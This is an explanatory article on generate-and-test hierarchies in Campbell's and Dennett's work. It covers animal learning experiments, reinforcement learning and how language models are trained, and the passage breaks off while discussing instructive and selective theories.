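# Generate-and-test hierarchies: from natural selection to learning, planning and culture, and how far they describe language models

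## What is a layered generate-and-test hierarchy?

A generate-and-test process produces candidates, checks them against some standard and keeps those that pass. In natural selection, organisms vary, some die early or fail to breed, and the genes of the rest carry on. The American psychologist Donald Campbell (1916–1996) and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) both argued that learning, planning and culture also work this way, as quicker and safer substitutes for natural selection. Together these processes form a hierarchy, in which the products of earlier selection test the candidates in later selection. Campbell and Dennett had animals and people in mind, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also acquire their abilities in stages, some of them by trial and reward. This raises the question of whether the same hierarchy describes them.

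Animals have several ways of finding food that isn't poisonous. Suppose the members of a species differ from birth in how they react to bitter tastes. Many plant poisons are bitter, so individuals that spit out bitter leaves have more offspring, and after enough generations nearly every newborn spits them out. No individual animal has learned anything, and many have died in the process.

An animal that learns from reward can find out which berries to eat within its own lifetime. It samples the berries in its patch, returns to the ones that filled its stomach and avoids the ones that gave it cramps. A mistake usually makes it ill for a few hours rather than killing it. Another animal has never tasted red berries but has watched a companion fall ill after eating them. When it finds some, its brain's representation of eating them leads to its representation of illness, and it walks past. A child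 whose grandmother has told her never to pick mushrooms with white gills can avoid them without having seen anyone fall ill. The people whose deaths led to the rule need not be her ancestors.

### Variants, test, retention

Campbell described the general scheme in a 1960 paper on creative thought and still used it in his last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997). The scheme requires a source of variants, a consistent test, and a way to preserve and reproduce the variants that pass. For the bitter leaves, mutation and the reshuffling of genes supply the variants, survival is the test, and the genes store the result. For the berries, the animal supplies the variants by sampling different kinds, its stomach tests them, and its brain stores the result as a changed readiness to eat particular kinds.

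The process needs variants to select from, and it must retain the selected ones so that each round can build on the last. Selection must also be consistent. If bitter leaves were poisonous in one generation and nourishing in the next, selection would keep reversing its earlier effects.

The parts can also get in each other's way. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, use the example of a salt crystal growing in a solution. Particles jostle about, and the few that happen to meet the crystal's surface in the right position stick there. If the solution is too hot, nothing stays put. At absolute zero nothing moves, so no new arrangement ever turns up. Growth needs a temperature somewhere in between. (The example also makes plain how little the scheme requires: there is no life in a salt solution, let alone a mind.)

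### What "blind" means

Campbell called the variation "blind", a word that has been controversial ever since. He reasoned that an explorer who already knows where to go is using old knowledge without adding to it. To gain new knowledge, the explorer has to go beyond what anyone already knew, with no more reason to expect success from the tries that will work than from those that will fail. Campbell wrote that the successful tries were "in origin as blind as those which failed".

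Blind variation means producing candidates without prior information about which will succeed. The candidates don't have to be random or equally likely. A thief who tries every combination on a three-digit bicycle lock in order, starting from 000, is systematic but still blind. An animal that always samples the nearest berry first is also blind if a berry's distance is unrelated to whether it is poisonous. Blindness comes in degrees, so a thief who knows that people often use their birthdays is slightly less blind.

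Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who did most to develop Campbell's theory of creativity, for years treated "blind" as meaning "random", though Campbell never required variations to be random. Simonton (2022) admits the mistake in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*. Campbell was partly to blame, because he gave examples and a few criteria instead of a definition. He later tried the word "unjustified" instead, but it never caught on.

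Simonton's repair is a formula for how "sighted" an idea is, *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*. Here *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the outset, *u* is its eventual usefulness, and *v* is how well the person knew that usefulness in advance, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An improbable idea (*p* = 0.1) that turns out very useful (*u* = 0.9), and whose usefulness the person partly knew in advance (*v* = 0.5), has a sightedness of 0.045, which is close to blind. However, a useless idea scores zero even when the person knew for certain that it was useless, so the formula doesn't distinguish this case from an uninformed guess. The verbal definition does, because it depends only on what information went into producing the candidate.

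Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* points out that any large supply of trials, guided or blind, will lead to adaptation if selection removes the bad ones and keeps the good ones. The success of Darwin's theory shows that blind variation is enough for evolution, not that evolution requires it. The artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon called the method "generate and test", a useful name because it leaves open whether the trials are blind.

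### How one selection comes to stand in for another

Testing everything against the world is slow, and it kills. Campbell explained in two steps how organisms get away from it.

The first is that knowledge retained from past selection can itself do the testing. An animal with an inborn dislike of bitterness, for example, can test a new leaf by taste before swallowing any poison in it. Campbell called this a *vicarious selector*, an internal check that stands in for a slower or more dangerous test by the world. Pleasure and pain are the vicarious selectors for everything an animal learns by reward. Dennett speculated about how they took on this role in a 1975 essay, *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, now a chapter of *Brainstorms* (1978). In his account, some animals have adjustable behaviour, along with internal events, "reinforcers", that make whatever the animal has just done more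 likely to recur. Mutants whose reinforcers respond to the wrong things die out. A few happen to have reinforcers that respond to food and bodily well-being, and their descendants inherit a capacity to learn. Pain can then do some of the selecting that previously only death did.

The selectors are themselves products of earlier selection, so the processes nest. For example, a cook thinks of putting raw kidney beans in a salad, remembers reading that they are toxic, and drops the idea. Here the test was the remembered warning. People passed that warning on because others had eaten such beans and been sick, so the earlier test was nausea. Nausea follows toxins because animals that didn't feel nauseous after eating them left fewer descendants. Bickhard and Campbell argue more generally that if something reliably guides a process to its target, the guidance is either luck or the product of earlier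 selection.

Campbell also made a stronger claim, that every such shortcut itself contains a blind trial-and-selection process. For example, a blind search of memory may replace a search on foot. Whether this holds for all adaptation is disputed, but it does resolve an apparent conflict with Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, where Francis Heylighen writes that new trials no longer need to be blind once stored knowledge can screen them. Even if an animal generates options blindly in its head, its first outward move may be much better than chance because it has already screened out the bad ones.

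A stand-in is useful only to the extent that it correlates with what it stands in for. Sweetness usually indicates energy, but saccharin is sweet and supplies none. If experimenters let a rat eat a new food and then inject the rat with a drug that makes it feel ill, it will later avoid food that looks and smells the same, even though the food was harmless. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett (1996) argues that the system is working as it should in this case, by erring on the side of safety.

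*The Organization of Knowledge*, a critique of Campbell's theory, makes a deeper complaint that Campbell never explained what it is for something inside an organism to stand in for something outside it. The critique looks for the answer in how the stand-in regulates behaviour and internal state, and argues that a theory built on selection alone can't account for that kind of organisation. Dennett's 1975 essay offers part of a reply. An internal selector can respond only to physical features of what it sorts, so those features must correlate reliably with what the sorted item would do if the animal used it to control behaviour. This tells us when a stand-in will work, but much less about how a brain acquires the organisation that maintains the correlation.

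### From Campbell to Dennett

The basic idea was old by 1960. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain had described creative thought in similar terms in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Simonton reports that Darwin bought Bain's book but never read it. Campbell kept finding more predecessors. Campbell's main addition was the hierarchy of vicarious selectors. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he named this approach to knowledge "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974. He came to think "selection theory" would have been a better name. By 1995 he had also stopped calling a well-adapted body a form of knowledge. He used "knowledge" only for the vicarious processes, such as vision and trial-and-error learning, that spare an organism a life-or-death test.

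The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner's *Selection by consequences* (1981, republished with commentaries in 1984) distinguishes three levels of selection. These are natural selection, operant conditioning (the shaping of an individual's behaviour by reward), and the evolution of cultures, which Skinner thought depended on effects on the group. Forethought is not a separate level. Each level deals with conditions that the previous one can't handle. Inherited behaviour, for example, works well only in conditions like those that selected it.

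Dennett's 1975 essay discusses the "law of effect", the principle that actions followed by reward tend to recur. Dennett thought the behaviourists were right to want such a principle, because it explains intelligent behaviour without presupposing intelligence, but wrong to look for rewards only in the outside world. The essay therefore gives the animal a second, "inner" environment, which supplies feedback on actions it has not yet performed. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees*, reads the essay as an early part of Dennett's long defence of the thesis that nothing ever becomes better adapted without some underlying form of trial and selection.

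Twenty years later Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) turned the sequence into a "Tower of Generate-and-Test" and named the inhabitants of its floors:

- A **Darwinian creature** is one whose behaviour natural selection has adapted, and it is "merely Darwinian" if nothing else has.
- A **Skinnerian creature** tries actions during its life and repeats those that brought a reward.
- A **Popperian creature** screens possible actions internally before performing any, which, in the words of the philosopher Karl Popper, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".
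- A **Gregorian creature**, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, thinks with tools, above all words, that it has taken over from its culture.

Each kind is a subset of the one before, so a human being belongs to all four. The 1995 book puts science at the top, as generate-and-test that people carry out deliberately and in public, where others can catch their mistakes. A footnote credits the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz with a similar series in 1973. Dennett called the tower "outrageously oversimplified" and warned in *Kinds of Minds* that its steps almost certainly don't match clear-cut periods in evolutionary history.

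### The layers compared

The entries below describe typical cases, and the times in particular vary a great deal.

| Layer | What varies | What tests it | Where the result stays | Length of a cycle | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (Darwinian) | Genes, and the bodies and instincts they help to build | Survival and reproduction | The population's genes | One generation | Death, or no offspring |
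| Learning by reward (Skinnerian) | Actions | Reinforcers such as pain or a full stomach | The individual's nervous system | Seconds to days | Pain or wasted effort, occasionally death |
| Internal screening (Popperian) | Actions not yet performed | Stored information about the world | The choice of action, sometimes memory | A moment to some minutes | A discarded option, or a real accident if the information is wrong |
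| Culture (Gregorian) | Words, rules, tools, methods | Use, imitation and criticism by other people | Memories, books, artefacts | Minutes to centuries | Often falls on whoever tried first, though a bad rule can spread |

Internal screening fits the scheme least well. An animal that considers jumping a stream, rejects the idea and walks round may keep no record of having done so, in which case "retention" lasts only as long as the choice. The last row conflates Skinner's third kind of selection, the long process by which a culture improves its words and methods, with Dennett's Gregorian creature, a person thinking with them at a given moment.

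### How language models acquire their abilities

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*. Large models have billions of them. The model takes in text as a series of pieces, each a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

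*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training. The training software feeds the model a passage from a huge collection of text and compares the model's predicted probabilities with the piece of text that came next. It then adjusts the weights slightly, usually by gradient descent, to make that piece more probable. Over trillions of pieces, these small adjustments turn random numbers into a model that can continue almost any kind of text.

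*Fine-tuning* is later training that changes the weights further, and it comes in two kinds. In fine-tuning by imitation, the model learns to predict examples that developers have chosen, such as questions with good answers, using much the same arithmetic as before. In fine-tuning by reward, the model writes its own answers and gets a score for each from a human rater, a second model that predicts human ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. The weights then shift to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

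In ordinary use, the model's weights don't change, but it can still adapt to material in its current input. This is called *in-context learning*. For example, given a short glossary of an invented language, the model may use it to translate a sentence. The adaptation is lost once the glossary is no longer in the input. In *tool use*, the model writes a request, such as for a web search or for a program to run, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This doesn't change the weights either, but a file that the program saved can still be there when the next conversation starts.

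## What separates the four kinds of creature?

Dennett's four names sort animals by how their behaviour comes to suit their surroundings, and how clever the behaviour looks is a poor guide to this. In *Losing Our Minds to Darwin*, the chapter of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that introduces the tower, Dennett compares a weaverbird building its hanging nest with a child who has studied the bird. The child could weave the same pieces of grass in the same order, and the two would look the same on film. But the bird apparently runs through a set of inherited routines, each containing just enough information for its own part of the job, and very little of this need be happening in the child's brain. Placing an animal in the tower therefore requires knowing what it would do if something changed.

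### Darwinian creatures

Before a merely Darwinian creature is born, natural selection has already settled how it will respond to its surroundings. Dennett borrows an example from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, a small vehicle with two light sensors, each of which drives the motor on the opposite side. More light on a sensor makes its motor run faster, so the vehicle always turns towards the light. An animal built like this steers well, but its steering never changes, even if predators start gathering where the light is. Only its lineage can change, and only if some members inherit different wiring. This works as long as the surroundings change more slowly than the lineage does.

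Imprinting is a borderline case. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and treats it as its mother from then on. Natural selection produced the tendency to follow, and experience determines what the gosling follows. But the gosling doesn't try several candidates and keep the best one, and it follows the wrong object just as faithfully.

Dennett also imagines animals whose behaviour can change during their lives but which can't favour the changes that helped. He supposes that they did no better than their hard-wired relatives, so flexibility alone isn't enough to move an animal up a level in his hierarchy.

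### Skinnerian creatures

Those animals lack reinforcers such as pleasure and pain. An animal that has them tries actions one at a time, and each result changes how likely it is to repeat the action. Godfrey-Smith, who revises Dennett's tower in *Towers and Trees*, adds that this change must last. An animal that pulls back from a shock, or keeps moving towards food while the smell gets stronger, is only steering its current movement. An animal that learns by reward responds differently the next time it is in a similar situation.

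This kind of learning presupposes reinforcers that point the right way. A mutant that enjoys cramps and dislikes a full stomach can't discover the mistake by further learning from reward, because it judges every result by the same faulty reinforcers. Animals do acquire some new reinforcers, as when a dog comes to like the click that always precedes a biscuit. But the click owes its effect to the biscuit, and the biscuit owes its effect to the dog's ancestry. The chain has to end in something inborn, which is why every Skinnerian creature is also a Darwinian one. (Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett mostly wrote as if the categories excluded one another, but both of Dennett's books describe them as nested.)

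Some simple animals are hard to classify. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, avoids food that has previously made it sick. The sickness may have punished the act of eating, or the worm may only have learned that a certain taste predicts sickness, which would make it what Godfrey-Smith calls a Humean creature. Sea anemones of one species fight each other, and the biologist Mark Briffa found that losers become less bold afterwards, even outside fights. They may have learned that fighting brings no benefit, but a general timidity after defeat would produce much the same behaviour.

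### Ten foods

An animal can learn from reward only if it survives its early choices. For example, an animal might face ten foods, of which one nourishes it and ends the search, one kills it, and eight do nothing. It picks at random and may pick the same useless food twice. Each pick has a 1/10 chance of being the nourishing food and a 1/10 chance of being the lethal one, and a useless food only prolongs the search. The animal therefore has a 1/2 chance of finding the nourishing food before the lethal one.

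An animal that remembers the useless foods and never repeats one reduces its average number of picks from 5 to 11/3, or about 3.7. Its chance of survival is still 1/2, because the lethal food kills it before it can learn to avoid that food.

Now add an internal filter that lets the lethal food through one time in ten and never blocks the other nine. On each pick, the animal eats the nourishing food with probability 1/10 and the lethal food with probability 1/100. The chance of finding the nourishing food first is

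0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 1/1.1,

or about 91%. More generally, if the filter passes the nourishing food with probability *h* and the lethal food with probability *f*, the chance is *h* / (*h* + *f*). A filter that blocks both equally often leaves the animal at 1/2, however strict it is. Dennett makes the same point without the algebra: tossing a coin or consulting an oracle is no better than blind trial, unless something with true information about the world has biased the coin.

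Learning from reward helps when the animal must find food repeatedly. Its chances of finding a nourishing meal on each of ten days are as follows.

| Animal | Survives the first day | Survives all ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor learning from reward | 50% | 0.1% |
| Learning from reward only | 50% | 50% |
| Filter only | 91% | 39% |
| Both | 91% | 91% |

An animal that learns from reward takes a risk when it first tries a food, then keeps returning to the food that fed it. Filtering out bad options before acting makes each attempt safer, but an animal that can only filter has to take a new risk every day because it doesn't learn which food fed it.

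This is true however the filter works. It could be an inborn dislike of a smell or careful reasoning about poison. Whether both should count as "Popperian" is disputed.

### Weak and strong readings of "Popperian"

Dennett's requirements for a Popperian creature are modest. It needs an "inner environment" that holds information about the outer one and uses it to select actions that would mostly succeed in the world too. This needn't be a replica of the world. An imagined stove, for example, doesn't have to be hot. A flight simulator can teach pilots what to do in an emergency, but Dennett thinks a book about emergencies would be equally Popperian, even if pilots learned less from it. The information may be inherited or acquired. One way to use it is through the body's reaction to a contemplated action, such as nausea, dizziness or fear.

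On this weak reading, an animal is Popperian if it uses any information to screen actions before performing them. Dennett therefore counts mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates as Popperian. He expects any purely Skinnerian animals to be simple invertebrates. He says Skinner's followers never managed to prove that their pigeons were not Popperian.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that Dennett "mishandles his own hierarchy" here. If experience only has to influence which actions an animal tries first, then an animal that has merely learned that one event predicts another already qualifies as Popperian. On Godfrey-Smith's *strong* reading, the animal must have an internal assessor of consequences. It has to work out what would happen if it did something, and choose on that basis. The stronger requirement is needed because each floor of the tower is supposed to be a further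 form of generate-and-test, and a filter that only biases the animal's first move tests nothing. Godfrey-Smith thinks people are Popperian in this sense and some mammals and birds might be.

The weak reading also breaks the nesting, because an animal with an inborn fear of heights and no ability to learn from reward would be Popperian without being Skinnerian. It would also be hard to distinguish from a Darwinian creature, such as the newborn that spits out bitter leaves. Dennett could reply that the filter must act on options the animal is considering, not just on things it encounters. He describes evolution as arranging a "negative rush" in response to the mere thought of certain actions. But this requires one process to produce the options and another to react to them, which is much of what Godfrey-Smith requires. The remaining dispute is whether the reaction must depend on a represented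 consequence or can simply be a feeling of dread.

### The visual cliff and the Garcia effect

Two of Dennett's examples easily satisfy the weak reading. In the visual cliff experiment, an infant who has just learned to crawl comes to a sheet of strong glass with a visible drop beneath it. Its mother beckons from a few feet away, but the infant hangs back, even though it has never had a fall and the glass would hold. Dennett attributes this to an innate aversion, so the information that screens the action before the infant performs it comes from the infant's ancestors. But the infant need not represent falling to behave this way. The sight of depth may trigger fear directly, and the fear may stop the crawling.

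Rats avoid a food if they felt ill after eating it. In this *Garcia effect*, mentioned earlier, the information comes from the animal's own life. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologist John Garcia and his colleague Robert Koelling gave rats water that was sweet and also "bright and noisy", because a light and a noise accompanied the drinking. Some rats then received electric shocks, and others were made ill by X-rays or a drug. The shocked rats later avoided bright, noisy water but not sweet water, and the rats that had been ill did the reverse (Garcia, 1981). Several journals rejected the paper, so Garcia's team repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Rats learned to avoid a size after shock and a taste after illness.

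The historical review *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* points out that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied. The finding adds a detail to the nesting of the categories. Experience tells the rat which taste to avoid, but inheritance has a large say in which signals the rat can connect with which harm. (It also calls for a small correction to Dennett, who includes the look of the food in what the rat learns to avoid. In the pellet experiment, the illness taught the rats nothing about how big the dangerous pellets were.)

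The Garcia effect doesn't establish strong Popperian abilities. The rat may refuse the sweet water because sweetness now disgusts it, without representing any future illness. People can react the same way. Someone who caught a stomach virus on the evening they ate oysters may be unable to eat oysters for years, even though they know the oysters were harmless, so their assessment of the consequences isn't what screens out the option.

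### Latent learning

Better evidence for the strong reading comes from animals that learn something before they have any use for it. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment with three groups of rats in a maze. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, each rat had one trial a day. The first group always found food in the goal box, the second never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards.

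The experimenters counted errors over 17 days. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, the group with regular food made steadily fewer errors, while the group without food improved only a little. The third group behaved like the rats without food until day 11. On day 12, after a single rewarded trial, it did as well as the rats that had found food every day. If reward had to strengthen each correct turn, the third group should have needed many more trials. These rats seem to have already learned the layout but lacked a reason to use it.

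Some behaviourists replied that exploration is its own reward because it satisfies a "curiosity drive". Dennett considers this an empty defence of their theory. If every environment is rewarding simply because there is something in it to learn, no experiment could show learning without reward. He still thinks curiosity is real and that any powerful learner needs it.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a related result that doesn't involve a maze. Experimenters trained thirsty animals to press a lever, some for water and others for a salt solution. None of the animals was short of salt at the time. Later the experimenters deprived them of salt and let them press the lever again, but this time it delivered no liquid. The animals that had earned the salt solution pressed more than those that had earned water, so they had stored a fact about the outcome before they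 had any use for it.

Latent learning shows that an animal has stored information, but not how the animal uses it. A rat might compare routes before it sets off. Or it might have learned which place follows which, so that each place on the way to the food now attracts it a little, without any comparison. Some observations of rats in mazes favour comparison. Rats often pause at a fork and look back and forth, which psychologists call "vicarious trial and error". Rats that do this more are better learners, and they do it less as the route becomes familiar. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, abolishes the behaviour. The hippocampus contains "place cells", each active when the rat is in a particular spot. While a rat hesitates at a fork, the activity of these cells can sweep ahead along the possible paths, and Dolan and Dayan report that the sweeps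 correlate with the rat's eventual choice. This comes close to observing an animal generate options in its head, but the correlation can't show that the rat evaluates each path and picks the better one.

Tolman concluded that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. In the 1940s his team tested this by training 56 rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then blocking the route to see whether they would take a direct one they had never used. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. This does not undermine the 1930 experiment, since a rat can know which turn leads where without knowing the straight-line direction of the goal.

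### Outcome devaluation

A *devaluation test* directly checks whether an animal acts because of the outcome it expects. Dolan and Dayan call an action *goal-directed* if it reflects knowledge of how the action relates to its outcome and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A *habit* is an action the animal repeats because past reward reinforced it, whatever the outcome is worth now.

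In the test, the animal first learns to press a lever for a particular food. The experimenter then spoils the food for the animal while the lever is out of reach. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it produces nothing. This matters because, if the spoiled food still arrived, the animal could learn from fresh experience to press less, as a Skinnerian creature can. With no food arriving, the animal can press less for the spoiled food than for an unspoiled one only by combining two things it learned separately: that this lever brings this food, and that this food is no longer any good.

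Experimenters commonly make a food less appealing either by making the animal ill after eating it, which produces the Garcia effect, or by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats first earned both food pellets and sugar solution. Experimenters then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, after they consumed one of the two, and with harmless salt water after they consumed the other. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice had 45 minutes with either the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing or a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. They ate about as much of either flavour, so general fullness doesn't explain the difference.

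After long training, especially with one action and one outcome, animals keep pressing for food they no longer want. Dolan and Dayan describe the same pattern in people. In a study led by Elizabeth Tricomi, people with little training pressed less for a food they had eaten too much of, but people with extensive training didn't. So an individual can perform the same action first as a goal-directed choice and later as a habit. Someone who moves house and then drives to the old address after work can still plan. The labels "Skinnerian" and "Popperian" therefore fit the control of particular actions better than whole animals.

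Of the four findings, devaluation is the best evidence that animals other than humans meet the strong reading. A rat that presses less after devaluation does seem to take a consequence into account, but it looks only one step ahead and has very few actions to choose from. A person imagining several ways to cross a river does much more. Godfrey-Smith, who looks for something like an internal experiment with causal reasoning, mentions related work on rats but leaves open how it bears on the question.

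### Model-free and model-based learning

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how a system can learn to get more reward, makes the contrast between habits and goal-directed actions precise. It describes a task by the states the learner can be in, the actions available in each state, the transitions between states that those actions cause, and the immediate reward of each state.

A *model-free* learner stores a single number for each action, its estimated worth, and corrects this number after each try. In the simplest case,

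new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value),

where *α* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. Suppose the food is worth 1, pressing the lever starts with a value of 0, and *α* is 1/2. After three presses the stored value has risen to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. When reward may come only after several steps, the learner can't wait for the end each time. It uses its own estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come:

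prediction error = reward now + value of next state − value of present state.

(This version leaves out any discount for delay.) Much evidence suggests that bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine cells signal this kind of error.

Now the experimenter spoils the food. The learner's stored value for pressing stays at 0.875, because it doesn't record what the reward was. Once pressing produces nothing, the value falls to about 0.44 after one press and lower after the next, but it falls just as much for a lever whose food is still good. A model-free learner therefore fails the devaluation test, as does an animal acting from habit.

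A *model-based* learner stores what leads to what. It knows that pressing brings the food and looks up what the food is worth now. Since the food is worth 0, the learner immediately values pressing at 0 too. For longer plans, it builds a tree of possible actions and their results, adds up the worth of the states along each branch and picks the best branch. The tree soon becomes unmanageable, since three options at each of ten steps make 59,049 sequences. Model-free learning avoids this calculation but needs much more experience and adjusts slowly when things change.

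Dolan and Dayan describe a task, devised by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, that distinguishes model-free from model-based learning in people. In an everyday version, the left door usually leads to a red room and the right door usually leads to a blue one. One time, the left door leads to the blue room instead, and there is money in it. A model-free learner then becomes more likely to choose the left door, because that choice was rewarded, whereas a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose the right door, because it usually leads to the blue room. In the experiment, people's choices mixed the two kinds of learning, in proportions that varied widely from person to person. When people had to do a second demanding task at the same time, their choices became mostly model-free.

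Model-free learning closely matches Dennett's Skinnerian creature, and model-based choice is the best available account of a strong Popperian one, with two qualifications. First, having a model isn't sufficient. Godfrey-Smith notes that researchers now use models to explain how animals learn to predict events as well as how they choose actions, and an animal could use a model to expect rain without ever using it to assess its own actions. Second, the two kinds of learning work together. A learner can run its model while resting and use the imagined results to correct its stored values, a technique computer scientists call DYNA. Bursts of place-cell activity in resting and sleeping rats, which replay recent paths forwards or backwards, may do something similar. If so, rats form their habits partly through mental practice.

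### Gregorian creatures

A Gregorian creature gets some of its solutions ready-made. Richard Gregory distinguished "potential intelligence", which a well-designed object can store, from "kinetic intelligence", which produces a good move on a particular occasion. His example was a pair of scissors. Somebody had to work out how to cut cloth quickly without cutting fingers, and anyone who picks up the scissors benefits from that work without repeating it, usually without knowing it took place. Dennett connects this with Darwin's insight that designing something takes a lot of work and copying it takes little. He adds that a tool is a sign of intelligence both because it takes some intelligence to recognise and look after it and because it makes its owner more capable.

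Dennett follows Gregory in counting words, or "mind tools", as the most important tools, because they improve both the options a person thinks of and the tests applied to them. In the example of the ten foods, a neighbour's warning could improve the test. If it reduces the chance of accepting the lethal food from one in ten to one in a hundred, the chance of survival rises from 91% to 99%. A tip about what to look for could improve the options. If it makes the nourishing food half of all picks and the other nine foods share the rest equally, the chance of survival is 90% even with no filter.

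This explains why information that arrives in words is valuable. Dennett also thinks that words change how a person thinks, and he uses labels to explain how. Someone searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key could not remember which ones they had checked, but if they tick each box after searching it, they only have to look. The tick has to be distinctive, since a faint smudge could be accidental, and the searcher has to remember what it means. Written arithmetic works the same way. Hardly anyone can multiply 217 by 436 in their head, but on paper the digits store the intermediate results and their arrangement in columns guides the next step.

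Words are labels that people can carry around in their heads. Dennett guesses that this starts when a child hears "Hot! Don't touch!" near the stove and begins to repeat the words there, at first with little idea of what they mean. As the sounds become familiar, the child associates them with the stove, the warning and backing away. Eventually the child can bring the label to mind, and the lesson with it, when no stove is in sight. The child can also examine such labels, compare them and combine them. Dennett presents this as speculation for others to test, but he thinks it explains why a polar bear can deal expertly with snow yet cannot consider snow in general.

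Dennett suggested a test case for what language adds. Most readers can easily imagine a man in a white lab coat climbing a rope with a red plastic bucket in his teeth. A laboratory chimpanzee recognizes men, ropes and buckets, but Dennett suspected that it couldn't combine them in its mind when none of them was present. He admitted that nobody knew.

Chimpanzees are also the obvious borderline case. Some populations fish for termites by pushing sticks into the mounds, while others leave the termites alone, which suggests a local tradition. The stick meets the test Gregory applies to scissors, because it makes its user better at getting food. But Dennett's definition concerns tools that add to the inner environment, and a chimpanzee could use a termite stick all its life without thinking any differently about anything else.

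Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries seeds in thousands of places, leaves litter where it has dug up and eaten them. The litter could show the bird which places it has already emptied. The biologist Russell Balda and colleagues tested this by removing the traces between some visits and leaving them between others. The birds did not do significantly better when the traces remained, but a wasted visit took only a few seconds in the laboratory, so they may have had little reason to use them. Even a clear success would have shown only that the birds used marks they had made themselves, not that they thought with tools other birds had invented.

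## Does all adaptation rest on blind trial and selection?

Campbell claimed in 1960 that blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge", and to every improvement in a system's fit to its environment. Dennett's 1975 essay on the law of effect defends a similar conclusion. If they are right, any apparent exception must involve a hidden process of selection. Rats that learn a maze before it contains any food are one such apparent exception, because they don't seem to be trying things out and keeping what works.

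### The argument for universal selection

The argument starts from the rule that a theory of intelligence may not presuppose intelligence. An economist can assume that buyers know what they want and reason about how to get it, but a psychologist has to explain how such creatures are possible. Dennett thinks crediting a wise creator or a clever little man at the controls of the brain doesn't help, because the intelligence of either would then need explaining. Natural selection satisfies the rule because it needs only variation, death and inheritance, and the law of effect satisfies it too. This doesn't show that they are the only theories that could, so the argument needs further support.

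The argument also depends on Campbell's premise that nobody can foresee new knowledge, so an explorer who goes beyond what they know is "fumbling in the dark".

Dennett reaches the same point by asking where a new design comes from. A learner ends up with a design it didn't have before, and some information must have singled out that design from all the others. There are only a few places it could have come from:

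- It may all come from outside, as when a programmer rewrites a chess program overnight. Then the program hasn't learned anything, and the programmer's own knowledge needs explaining.
- The old design may already guarantee the new one, as a caterpillar's genes guarantee wings. Then an earlier process did the designing.
- Otherwise the old design leaves the new one open, and something arbitrary helps to settle it, such as a random event in the learner or whatever input happens to arrive.

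A learner's arbitrary changes are unlikely to be improvements unless it can reject bad ones using information it already has. Dennett counts this rejection as testing, so he concludes that all genuine learning involves generate-and-test at some level.

Any real gain must therefore come from blind variation and selection, or from a mechanism that selection built. The *strong claim* is that every adaptive process is itself selective, while the *weak claim* is only that selection lies somewhere in its history. Someone who solves an anagram by shuffling letters fits both claims. Someone who recognises the anagram from last week's newspaper fits only the weak one, because they aren't testing anything. Campbell held both claims. In his essay, Dennett asserts the strong claim for genuine learning, but he also says that whenever a learner's guesses are better than chance, we should ask where that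 advantage came from, and that the answer will always end in some earlier generate-and-test.

We therefore can't tell from watching a clever performance when the cleverness arose. Dennett (2001), in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, imagines that Dr Frankenstein builds a robot called Spakesheare, which sits down and types a play. The typing would look the same whoever composed the play. If the play was already in the robot's memory, Frankenstein is the author. If Frankenstein gave the robot only a stock of artificial memories and a desire to write, and it tried out and discarded thousands of combinations, then Spakesheare did most of the composing.

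### The record of instructive theories

The alternative to a selective process is an *instructive* one, in which information from the environment directly determines how the system changes. Someone with ten keys to a locked door uses selection if they try each key until one turns. They would use instruction if they pushed a blank piece of brass into the lock, looked at the marks the mechanism left, and filed the brass to match. The educational psychologist Gary Cziko gives this example in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles* (1995).

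Cziko's case for selection is partly historical. In another chapter, *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, he argues that biologists have repeatedly explained a good fit first by instruction and later by selection. Lamarck thought that animals changed in response to their surroundings and passed the changes on. Darwin replaced this with selection among variants that arose without regard to their usefulness, though he never entirely gave up Lamarck's idea.

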